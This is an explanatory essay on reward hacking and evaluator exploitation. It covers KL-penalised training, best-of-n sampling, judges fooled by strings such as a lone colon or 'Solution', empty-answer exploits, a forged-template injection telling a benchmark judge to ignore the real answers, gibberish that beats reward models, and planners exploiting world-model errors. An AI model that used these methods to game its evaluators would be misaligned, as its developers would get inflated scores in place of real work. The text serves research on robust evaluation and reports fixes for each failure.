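
A language model computes the probability of each token with the softmax function, whose outputs are always above zero. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero, and the reachable set contains every string up to the maximum length. An attacker who could submit any answer to the evaluator would choose from the same strings, so the best possible score is the same for the attacker and the generator. In practice, developers often block the least likely tokens at each step, which removes some strings from the reachable set.

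Text also makes the attacker's task harder. An attacker can shift every pixel in an image slightly in the direction of the gradient, but tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this makes the search combinatorial, with the number of possible strings growing exponentially with length, so standard gradient methods work less well. They were describing attacks that make chatbots misbehave. In early 2025, people were still better at these attacks than automated methods were.

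The remaining difference between a text generator and an input-space attacker is probability. A generator may be extremely unlikely to write a particular string that fools the evaluator, and its search may never find that string.

### The price of an unlikely answer

Developers usually penalize a language model during training for moving away from the model it started as. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

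E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, E[R(x, y)] is the average score of π's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. To calculate it in nats, we divide each answer's probability under π by its probability under π₀, take the natural logarithm, and average over the answers π writes.

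If training makes the model give one particular answer every time, the answer's probability rises from p to 1, and the divergence is ln(1/p). If the answer depends on a single token that had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the divergence is about 9.2 nats. For a string of 20 such tokens, which had a probability of 1 in 10^80, it is about 184 nats.

The formula from the drawer experiments, which weights each behaviour's old probability by e^(score/β), also gives the score lead a trick needs to become common. If all ordinary answers score the same, a trick makes up half of the trained model's answers when its lead over them is about β times the negative log of its old probability, in nats. With β = 0.1, the one-token trick needs a lead of 0.92 points and the 20-token string needs 18.4. A judge that can only award 0 or 1 can't give a lead of 18.4, but a reward model with no upper limit on its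 scores might.

The formula assumes that training finds the string. In a run that samples a million answers, an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 turns up about a hundred times, and training can reinforce it each time. But the chance that the 20-token string turns up even once in the same run is about 1 in 10^74.

Long gibberish is out of reach for plain sampling, but reinforcement learning could find it in stages if each added token raised the score a little. Once the first rare token has become common, the model only has to come across the second. Twenty stages of about 10,000 samples each would take about 200,000 samples.

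### Drawing many answers and keeping the best

A developer can also optimize against a reward model without training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

To work out the divergence, rank all possible answers by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that an ordinary sample is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n samples lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

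KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. It grows slowly because, with n samples, the method can make a string at most n times as likely as it was. With 60,000 samples, the one-token trick has a 99.8% chance of appearing, while the 20-token string has a chance of at most 6 in 10^76.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much optimization a reward model can withstand. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They used its verdicts on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, then optimized against the smaller ones and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

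best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000. According to this formula, the gold score returns to its starting value at four times the divergence at which it peaks. For reinforcement learning, the factor is about 7.4.

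Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same effect, so a given number of nats represents different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run would. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

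Their experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, but the pattern has held up since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data. It finds that true performance grows roughly as

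√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed. For 100,000 comparisons, ln M is about 11.5. The law leaves out constant factors, but if we ignore them, divergence beyond about 11.5 nats brings no further improvement. One rare token costs 9.2. A limit on divergence that is loose enough to allow all the useful learning may therefore also leave room for a short trick. More data raises the ceiling very slowly, since doubling it to about 23 nats would take 10^10 comparisons instead of 10^5.

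### Judges that accept a colon

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding such short tricks when a training run went wrong. They were training a language model on problems with known answers, using a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, as a judge that compared each response with the reference answer and returned yes or no. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The model had learned to write only an opening phrase, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting it.

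They then submitted ten such strings, including a colon and a single space, as complete answers to the questions in five collections. The table shows how often several judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for any string and collection |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
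| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All these judges were given the reference answer and only had to reject a colon as not matching it. The commercial models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but larger models weren't reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models that judged reasonably well, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer of the strings than those with 32 and 72 billion.

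Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts sometimes made the results much worse. On grade-school arithmetic, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero. The question may have led the judge to work on the problem instead of comparing the two answers. On general reasoning questions, removing it lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

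Zhao and colleagues trained a repaired judge, Master-RM-7B. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test strings was among the added sentences, so the judge had learned to reject more than a fixed list. It still agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did.

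### What a policy finds by itself

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, studied how often a model learns such tricks in training without any help. They trained a half-billion-parameter language model on 500 mathematics problems. Its only reward was a yes-or-no verdict from a larger model, Qwen3-30B, acting as judge. In five of ten runs with different random seeds, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. With a second set of problems, this happened in three of ten runs.

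Across both sets, 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were empty. To write an empty answer, a model only has to choose the end-of-text token first, so the probability of this exploit is the probability of that one token.

A more capable policy cheated less. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers, compared with an average of 655 for the small model, although a few very bad runs raised that average. The larger model solved more of the problems honestly, so it had less to gain from an empty answer.

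Li and colleagues also searched for strings that fool each judge by following the continuations, up to seven tokens long, that the judge's own model predicted as most likely for an answer. For most judges and problem sets, they collected a pool of strings of which at least one worked on over 90% of the problems. Replacing the whole answer with "Okay," made Qwen3-30B accept 85% of the wrong answers in one set of mathematics problems. The strings worked much less often when added to the end of a complete wrong solution. One judge accepted 58.1% of these on average, another accepted 27.5%, and the other general-purpose judges accepted at most 23%.

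These tests poorly predicted what happened in training. Some string in the pool fooled a judge called Omni-Judge on nearly every mathematics problem, but the small policy trained against it never found those strings. Another judge, general-verifier, resisted almost the whole pool, but all five training runs against it collapsed. The policy learned to stop before giving an answer, and the verifier made up the missing answer and approved it. Testing an evaluator on known attacks can therefore miss the exploit a policy will find and reveal others the policy won't find.

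Li and colleagues then retrained Qwen3-30B to reject the strings they had found. None of the runs against the retrained judge collapsed, and the average number of wrong answers accepted on the first set fell from 655 to 42. The retraining used strings that imitate chat formatting, but it also stopped nearly all the empty answers.

### Forging the rest of the judge's input

A generator controls only its own answer, but the judge's input also includes the question, instructions and often a competing answer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an answer can interfere with these other parts.

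A "null model" is a program that returns the same fixed text whatever the question. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference model's answer and picks the better one. When tested on this benchmark, null models whose texts contained self-praise or an instruction to choose them won less than 1% of the time.

Another fixed text imitated the layout of the judge's input. It closed the field meant for the answer, added an instruction to ignore the answers above, and supplied a new question, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. The judge compared these empty answers instead of the real ones. Since they were equally good, the judge's tendency to pick the first answer decided the result, and Zheng and colleagues had arranged the labels so that picking the first counted as a win for the null model. The text won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's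 correction for length.

They then added a prefix of scrambled text, which they improved by making random changes and keeping those that raised the judge's preference. This brought the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model. They did this without seeing the benchmark's questions. They had earlier optimized a scrambled string without the forged layout, but it hadn't worked on this judge.

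People designed this exploit from their knowledge of the layout. By the earlier arithmetic, a model that had never seen the layout would be extremely unlikely to write the whole text by chance. But a model that has read the judge's template, or Zheng and colleagues' paper, could be much more likely to write it than a given string of 20 unrelated tokens, because each line of the forgery makes the next one likely.

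### Rewarding a policy for being wrong

Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to find a reward model's errors. When the target reward model scored an answer higher than it would score an ordinary one, the language model's reward was that score minus about ten times a second reward model's score. The reward was therefore highest for answers that the target scored high and the second model scored low.

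They compared it with a policy trained in the ordinary way against the target's score, but for three times the training length that gave the best results. An attack counted as a success if the target preferred it to another answer but people preferred the other answer.

| Reward model attacked | Ordinary overtraining | Policy trained to find errors |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
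| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

The first reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. The second tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one reward model to another.

Both policies started from Llama-3.1-8B and could write any string. In a separate test with a stand-in for human judgment, the overtrained policy's answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting, so it was often still earning its score through quality, not by exploiting the evaluator's errors. Of the experiments on text, this one gives the clearest evidence that a generator can fail to find evaluator errors that are both reachable and numerous, at least over a training run of this length.

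Bukharin and colleagues also used the attacks to repair the reward model. They added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an attack, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, their method no longer found any successful attacks. Ordinary training against the repaired model continued to improve answers for two to three times as many steps. The procedure took three times as much computing power as ordinary training, and it can't find errors that the second reward model shares.

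### Gibberish, with and without gradients

The strings in these experiments differ greatly in how probable they are under a language model. Researchers often report a string's perplexity, whose natural logarithm is the average negative log-probability per token in nats. Li and colleagues put the perplexity of their own strings between 1 and 100, and that of strings from gradient-guided attacks between 1 million and 100 million.

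| String | Nats per token | Nats for the whole string |
|---|---|---|
| Seven likely tokens (Li and colleagues) | 0 to 4.6 | 0 to 32 |
| The 20-token example | 9.2 | 184 |
| Gradient-guided string, if 20 tokens long | 13.8 to 18.4 | 276 to 368 |

A gradient-guided attacker writes the string directly, so it can use one that a text generator would be very unlikely to produce. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has to sample a string before it can learn from it, which explains why it often exploits the evaluator with empty answers and opening phrases.

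But reinforcement learning can find long gibberish under the right conditions. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked a Skywork reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark. They passed the attacking model's output through a fixed table that replaced each token with a randomly chosen one, so its fluent sentences reached the reward model as nonsense. They trained the attacking model using only the reward model's scores, without its gradients and without a KL penalty.

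The scrambled answers' average score rose from −18.15 before training to +43.78 by the end, when all 800 test answers beat GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, which averaged +17.48. One answer, to a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, consisted of programming terms and fragments of several languages. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat GPT-5, so the reward model doesn't simply give nonsense high scores. The average score climbed during training, as it would if the search could improve in stages.

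The table also left the attacking model no practical way to produce a sensible answer. The model would have had to write the exact nonsense that the table converts into one, which is as improbable as any other long string. An ordinary language model starts out writing sensible answers and would have to abandon them. The experiment shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and that a search guided only by scores can find it, but ordinary training starts from a much less favourable position for finding it.

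A penalty for diverging from the starting model would also make a difference. The gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points, a lead that 263 nats of divergence would cancel at β = 0.1. Over 2,048 tokens, the maximum length in the experiment, that is 0.13 nats per token. The gibberish would keep its lead only if the starting model gave each token a probability of about 88% or higher. Very repetitive text can be that predictable, but a jumble of code and foreign words usually isn't.

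Answer length may matter too. In a variant where Zhang and colleagues passed one model's token numbers to a reward model with a different vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of the trained answers scored about 7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. A search limited to shorter answers might have missed this exploit.

### When the text has to run

A limit similar to the physical one applies again when the evaluator scores what the text does. Suppose a language model writes a program, and the score depends on the results of running it on test cases. The model can still write any string, but it no longer chooses the evaluator's input directly. If a test requires the prime factors of a 600-digit number, the checker just multiplies the proposed factors together, and an opening phrase can't make wrong factors give the right product.

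Similarly, a proof checker that verifies every step of a formal proof accepts a false theorem only if the checker or its axioms contain an error. A generator may still prove a different statement from the one its developers intended if they wrote it incorrectly.

Tests of code leave more room for exploits. If a program has to pass ten fixed tests and the model can work out the expected results, it can write a program that merely looks up those ten results and is wrong on everything else. Such a program is an error in the tests that a short, ordinary-looking text can reach. (An agent with access to the test files might change them instead.)

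Strict checkers also make more mistakes on honest work. Zhao and colleagues compared language-model judges with math-verify, a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether two mathematical answers agree. An output containing only a colon gives math-verify nothing to match. But on a benchmark of human-checked answers, math-verify was right 67% of the time and GPT-4o 94%.

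## Planners that score imagined outcomes

A planner with a world model can score outcomes before they happen. It may predict and score thousands of action sequences and then carry out only one, so physics constrains only that one. Real outcomes have to happen before they can be scored. For example, a program has to run before it can pass a test, and a stack of toys has to stay up before a camera can record it.

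### Predictions in place of a camera

In the earlier notation, the evaluator normally scores x = O(s(H)), the picture of the room after the last action. In what the survey *World Models* (2026) calls imagination-based planning, it scores a prediction instead:

x̂ = M(current picture, a(0), …, a(H−1))

Here M is the world model. No room, lamp or lens comes between its output and the evaluator.

The search therefore ranges over everything M can output for some sequence of actions. Engineers train M to predict recorded outcomes, so for actions unlike the recorded ones, its prediction may be a picture that no room could produce. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports such impossible states in a planner for a simulated robot in a maze. The planner's upper levels choose subgoals for the lower levels to reach. When translated into maze coordinates, 2.31% of the top-level subgoals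 lay inside walls. On tasks that the planner solved in some runs and failed in others, such subgoals were more than twice as common in the failed runs.

### A falling tower and a hidden mess

Suppose the tidying robot compares three plans, with these invented scores:

| Plan | Predicted score | Score of the real picture | Is the room tidy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the toys in their box | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
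| Stack the toys in a tall, neat tower | 0.98 | 0.30 | No |
| Push the toys under the sofa | 0.97 | 0.97 | No |

The robot picks the tower, which falls over. The world model wrongly predicted that it would stand, but the evaluator's score of 0.98 might have been correct for a standing tower. If the robot can't reach the blocks it needs for a tower, it picks the sofa. The world model then predicts the outcome correctly, but the evaluator scores it incorrectly.

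These failures need different remedies. Comparing predicted scores with real ones reveals the tower failure but not the sofa failure. A robot that looks again after each step can also replan when the tower falls. A better world model would prevent the tower failure, but it could make the sofa failure more likely, because the robot could then rely on tricks that it would previously have failed to carry out.

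Physical limits turn many fooling inputs into failures like the tower. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that a certain wave of the robot's arm will make the camera record the speckled pattern that scores 0.99. When the robot waves its arm, the camera records an ordinary messy room, and the evaluator gives that image a low score. The physical limit has kept the final image from fooling the evaluator, but the toys are still on the floor and the arm may have hit a lamp.

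### Longer searches and worse plans

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a world model and uses it to choose actions, have long known that a planner can exploit the model's errors. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reviews this work. Several groups had described such planning as an attack on the model. Boney and colleagues showed a case where the real return fell from one round of planning to the next while the predicted return stayed high. To keep plans close to recorded behaviour, they added a network that had learned what recorded trajectories look like. Others planned with several models at once or penalized plans that entered regions where the model was uncertain.

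Tian and colleagues measured the problem in newer world models, which predict the features that an image network would compute from a future picture, instead of the picture itself. The goal is also a picture, and the evaluator measures how far the predicted features are from the goal's features. The planner uses the cross-entropy method:

1. It draws 300 random sequences of actions and predicts where each one leads.
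2. It keeps the 30 sequences that end closest to the goal.
3. It draws 300 new sequences from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats the process for 30 rounds.

Planners usually carry out only the final plan. Tian and colleagues instead tried out the current plan after every round, each time from the same starting point. In a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, which was the peak, then 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Yet the predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout the usual 30 rounds. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from some round had solved.

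The planner needed few candidates and few choices to do this. It had scored 3,300 sequences when its success peaked and 9,000 by the end of round 30, and each sequence contained only 25 actions. An attacker who edits an image can set 150,528 values. But the planner was exploiting the evaluator and the world model together, and a short sequence of actions can make a world model's predictions very inaccurate.

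These failures were like the one with the tower. When Tian and colleagues applied the same distance measure to the picture the agent actually reached, the measure correctly placed the agent far from the goal.

Wall was also an unusually bad case. The position labels in its training data disagreed with the pictures, and the failing plans exploited the mismatch. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels solved 82% of the problems. However, Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

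### Failing plans that look realistic

Failing plans were hard to recognize from their predicted outcomes alone. On Wall, all but one had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real picture would be. Guessing would rate a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one 50% of the time. The best test that used only the predictions did so 56% of the time on Wall and 63% on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

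When Tian and colleagues restricted every action to the range found in the training data, the share of lost problems on Wall fell from 52% to 37%. On Cube it stayed at 16%, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The paper's repair checks whether a plan is consistent with its predicted effects. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. The planner then penalizes any plan whose actions add up to a different total. With this penalty, success on the Wall task rose from 39% to 76%, and from 56% to 94% for another planner and world model.

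The check favours changes that the agent's actions could plausibly cause, which restores a physical limit on imagined outcomes. It wouldn't stop the robot from pushing toys under the sofa, because those movements really would produce the imagined picture.

### Choosing a plan and improving one

Some planners follow a gradient instead of drawing random action sequences. They compute how the predicted score changes with each action, then adjust the actions to improve it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that engineers train world models only to predict the next state, so these gradients need not be well-behaved. To address this, the paper trains the world model on trajectories altered to make the model's predictions as wrong as possible.

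Liu and colleagues explain why a world model can be good at comparing plans and still be bad at improving them. For a plan a, let C(a) be the true distance from the goal at the end and ε(a) the amount by which the model underestimates it:

predicted distance = C(a) − ε(a)

If the model underestimates every plan by 10, it still ranks them correctly, because the 10 cancels out. But a planner that follows the gradient moves in the direction

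−∇C(a) + ∇ε(a)

The first term moves the plan toward actions that bring the agent closer to the goal. The second moves it toward actions whose outcomes the model overrates, and it can outweigh the first even when the model's errors are small, if those errors change quickly as the actions change.

In the maze, 10 gradient steps reduced the true error (the squared distance from the subgoal in the model's feature space) from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the true error was 23.4, and the amount by which the model underestimated it had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

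Liu and colleagues then gave the same model eight candidate plans at a time from three sources. They reset the simulator and carried out every plan to check whether the model had chosen well.

| Source of the eight plans | How often the model picked the best | True error of its pick | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded behaviour | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
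| A network trained to propose plans for a given goal | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Guessing would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model's scores were not useful for choosing among plans that a search had already optimized against it. The model ranked plans from recorded behaviour most accurately, but few of those led towards the goal. The proposal network had learned from recordings which actions lead from one place to another, and its plans were both useful and easy to rank. Choosing the best of 100 proposals gave a true error of 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any number of steps tested.

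Gentler optimization also worked better in this maze. That may not hold where the recordings contain no good way to reach the goal, because the network proposes plans similar to the recorded ones.

### An actor that wants high grades

In 2022, two AI alignment researchers made a more general argument about agents in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. Suppose people want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. If the actor aims only for a high grade, it will favor a plan that makes the grader return an enormous number by mistake over one that would produce many diamonds but get a lower grade.

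As with the robot arm's action sequences, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The argument is that, among so many plans, some will exploit a flaw in almost any grader. If a group of people grades each plan by studying it, for instance, some plan may contain text that confuses or manipulates them. This can happen without the actor tampering with anything. The same problem arises if the group is hypothetical and the agent calculates what it would conclude.

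The two researchers compare a child who wants to work hard with a child who wants his mother to judge that he works hard. At first both children study. As the second child learns more about how his mother judges him, he finds easier ways to win her approval, such as spending time near a teacher she likes.

The argument relies on the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to be overrated. In a simple model, each plan's grade is its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-graded plan has an average grade of about 2.2 when chosen from 10 plans and about 5.4 when chosen from 10,000. Half of the average grade is error in both cases, so the longer search raises both the overestimate and the true value from 1.1 to 2.7 and is still worthwhile.

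Rare but very large errors change this, as in the earlier example of one fooling input in ten million. If one plan in 100,000 has a true value of 0 and a grade of 20, a search through a million plans will almost certainly include such a plan, and the actor will choose it. The curse is disastrous only when the grader makes errors like these. Image classifiers make them, but it's less clear how many other graders do, or how large their errors are.

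The two researchers considered several repairs and found them inadequate:

- **Discounting very high grades.** This requires accurate beliefs about how large the errors are, and a wide search will find the places where those beliefs are wrong.
- **Making the grader more capable along with the actor.** Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but perhaps not when the inventor knows how the checker works and is trying to fool it.
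- **Accepting any plan above a threshold.** Bad plans may pass the threshold too.
- **Choosing at random from the best few percent of some ordinary set of plans.** Somebody then has to supply a set in which the best few percent really are good.

A grader that awards 1 to one exact plan and 0 to everything else can't be exploited, but its makers must already know what they want the agent to do. The researchers recommended abandoning the design. They thought an agent should care about diamonds directly and use its evaluations only to compare a few plans.

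The size of the plan space supports the claim that fooling plans exist, but it also makes them harder to find. The experiments by Tian and colleagues are more worrying than the exponential number of possible plans, because a guided search found serious errors after trying only thousands of candidates. But those errors were in the world model, while the argument is about errors in the grader.

### Diamonds and Liemonds

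In an online discussion, people disputed whether an agent's values need to withstand the agent's own search. One commenter thought they don't, because an agent that wants diamonds will ask its planning routine how to get diamonds and has no reason to ask which situation would maximize the output of its own value function. People plan similarly, building on methods that have worked before and avoiding those likely to mislead them, such as hiring someone to write the most convincing proposal possible.

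Another commenter answered with a hypothetical object called a Liemond, a fake that the agent's value function counts as a diamond but that takes far fewer resources to make. An agent could prefer Liemonds without examining its values for flaws. It would only have to compare ways of getting more of what it values, and Liemonds would score much higher. The outcome would satisfy the agent but not the people who wanted diamonds.

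The first commenter replied that nobody makes Liemonds by accident while trying to make diamonds. Training rewarded the agent for steps that lead to diamonds, such as studying geology or visiting jewellers, and those steps don't lead to Liemonds. The agent had never made a Liemond in training, so training had never strengthened any tendency to look for one.

But a capable agent also considers plans it has never tried. The second commenter described a person who wants to save lives and considers freezing people's heads to upload their minds to a computer later, though nothing in that person's past rewarded the idea. The agent may also have absorbed its evaluator's mistakes during training. If the evaluator slightly overrates blue diamonds, training will push the agent towards blue ones, and an agent that later finds blue paint may start painting diamonds.

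The two commenters agreed on one design: an agent that uses a world model to search through possible futures, and takes the action its value function scores highest, is optimizing for that score. They still disagreed about whether capable agents will work this way. The first argued that no real agent can compare every plan, so it must narrow its search, and experience will steer it towards sensible plans. The second saw no reason to expect the narrower search to leave out the plans that the evaluator wrongly scores highly. Training the world model to find better plans would probably also help it find more of these misjudged ones.

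The Liemond example assumes three of the four conditions for exploiting an evaluator: the Liemond exists, the agent can make it, and it scores higher than the honest route. Only the fourth condition, search, is in dispute, and neither commenter had an experiment to settle it. The first commenter's defence doesn't apply to the planners that Tian and colleagues tested, because they choose plans only by score. Physical limits don't rule out the Liemond either, because the agent can make one.

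### The most face-like image

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could lead to a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that one could equally call faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong. Yet networks trained on photographs don't leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Almost all the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits look normal, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. She suggested that if AI learns her values as well as it learns faces, it may carry them out better than she does.

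Nate Soares, another AI researcher, replied that he would be impressed when the image a network rates as most face-like looks human.

Grace and Soares were describing different uses of a network. The portraits came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell these images from real photographs. The website samples from the generator, which tends to produce the kinds of image that were common in its training data. Soares wanted the image that the discriminator would score highest, which somebody would have to search for.

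In a similar search, Tian and colleagues adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier classified it as a tabby cat with 99% probability, though it looked nothing like a cat. The result supports Soares's expectation about maximizing, but it isn't evidence against Grace's observation about what networks learn.

Her defenders said that people who want a picture of a face just sample one, and that generators produce good faces however much computing power goes into them. Critics answered that sampling only reproduces what the data already contain, and that the errors return when developers train a system to raise a score, as they must if it is to do better than people at some task. The portrait network's generator and discriminator also resemble the actor and the evaluator in many reinforcement-learning systems. One critic predicted that the faces would become strange if developers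 stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator against it.

The formula from the drawer experiments, with its factor of e^(score/β), covers a scale from sampling to maximizing. When β is very large, the scores hardly matter, and the formula gives ordinary sampling from the old distribution. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring option remains, however improbable it was. One of Grace's defenders mentioned that some planners built on image-generation methods have a similar setting. Giving the score more weight produces plans that score higher but look less realistic.

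### Keeping the best of 10,000

The commenter who defended reflective agents proposed a method between those extremes. It samples 10,000 images from a good face generator, scores them with a face classifier that an attacker could easily fool, and keeps the five with the highest scores. The commenter bet that all five would be faces. An image that fools the classifier might score higher than any of them, but the generator would be very unlikely to produce one.

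The commenter who had invented the Liemond largely accepted this, but noted that the method limits how hard anyone can optimize. Picking one of 10,000 generated images makes any given image at most 10,000 times as likely as before, as in best-of-n sampling from a language model. The method is therefore safe only while fooling images are much rarer than one in 10,000, and developers may not know how rare they are. The protection also disappears if developers train the generator itself to raise the classifier's score.

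Neither commenter reported trying this with faces. In the maze experiments of Liu and colleagues, choosing among 100 proposals from a trained network avoided most of the errors that gradient search exploited, which supports the prediction.

A realistic candidate can still be a bad one. In the drawer experiments, every candidate was a real rollout, but most of those the reward model scored highest showed a robot opening the wrong drawer. A generator trained on such recordings would often propose the wrong drawer. Sampling from it would exclude speckled patterns and subgoals inside walls, much as physics does, but not mistakes that look like ordinary behaviour.

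## The argument that a rich set of actions erases the difference

The tidying robot can't make the wall camera record coloured speckle by rearranging toys, but it could hold a tablet in front of the lens and display the speckle there. Examples like this suggest that physical limits protect an evaluator only from agents that have little to work with. The argument has three steps:

1. Actions combine over time, so the number of states an agent can reach multiplies with its horizon.
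2. Some sequences of actions obtain or build a tool that can produce arbitrary inputs, such as a screen, a printer or a program.
3. An agent capable enough to use such a tool can give its evaluator any input, so it has become an input-space attacker.

A language model can write any string, so the conclusion already holds for it. For agents that have to move things, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) offer some general support in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong in theories of rational action when the agent is part of the world it acts on. They claim that a large and sufficiently rich search space must contain some adversarial strategies. They don't prove this, and it is unclear whether a robot arm and a box of toys make a sufficiently rich space.

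### What more steps add

Over 100 steps, the robot's arm has about 10^334 possible action sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by 2,187 (3^7).

The number of states the robot can reach grows much more slowly than the number of action sequences, because many sequences end in the same state. Suppose the camera can distinguish 1,000 positions of each motor, and 100 values of each of the six numbers that describe a toy's position and orientation. Seven motors and twenty toys then allow at most 10^261 arrangements, 10^21 for the arm times 10^240 for the toys. On average, at least 10^73 sequences lead to each arrangement. Once the robot has time to reach every arrangement, a longer horizon adds no new ones.

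The first step of the argument therefore depends on the second. A tablet with a million pixels adds millions of variables, so the number of possible states is no longer the obstacle.

Chance aside, the robot still can't reach more pictures than it has action sequences, whatever tools it uses. The evaluator's input has 150,528 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^362,500 pictures. The arm would need at least 108,500 steps to have that many sequences, which would take seven and a half days at six seconds per step. In ten minutes, its movements can specify at most about 139 characters of text, which is enough for a web address but not for every pixel of a picture.

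A robot with a tablet is therefore still far from being able to choose any input, so the argument's third step overstates what a tool provides. But the robot needs only one input that scores highly, and that input may have a short description. If the tablet already holds the evaluator's parameters and a program that computes adversarial images, the robot only has to start the program.

### A tablet in front of the lens

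Suppose the tablet fills the camera's view. The robot's easiest option is to display a photograph of the same room taken yesterday, after the robot had actually tidied it. This requires no gradient or search, and the room's high score yesterday shows that the photograph will score well too. Training the network to resist adversarial patterns wouldn't help, because the picture does show a tidy room and the network scores it correctly.

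With its seven motors alone, the robot could change the picture in only a few independent ways and achieve less than 1% of the attacker's effect. If it instead displayed a computed pattern on a tablet, it could change every part of the picture separately.

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers put a digital screen on the side and rear of a car. The screen switched between several adversarial patches as the surroundings changed, and the detector YOLOv2 failed to find the car in about 90% of video frames.

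Kurakin and colleagues had called their success with printed photographs a lower bound because they had not accounted for the camera when computing their patterns. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) presents an attack with a transparent display that does account for the camera. The method models how the camera's optics transform a displayed pattern, then uses that model to compute the pattern. The paper reports that the resulting attacks withstand changes in lighting much better than earlier physical attacks and evade leading detection methods.

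In both experiments, people chose the equipment, installed it and knew what they wanted it to do. The experiments show that a screen can fool a camera-based system, but not that a robot would find this method on its own.

### What the camera still removes

Light from a tablet's screen still passes through the camera's lens, so no tablet can make the camera record a single white pixel surrounded by pure black ones. The screen also reflects light from the room, which limits how dark its blacks can be, and it may sit slightly askew.

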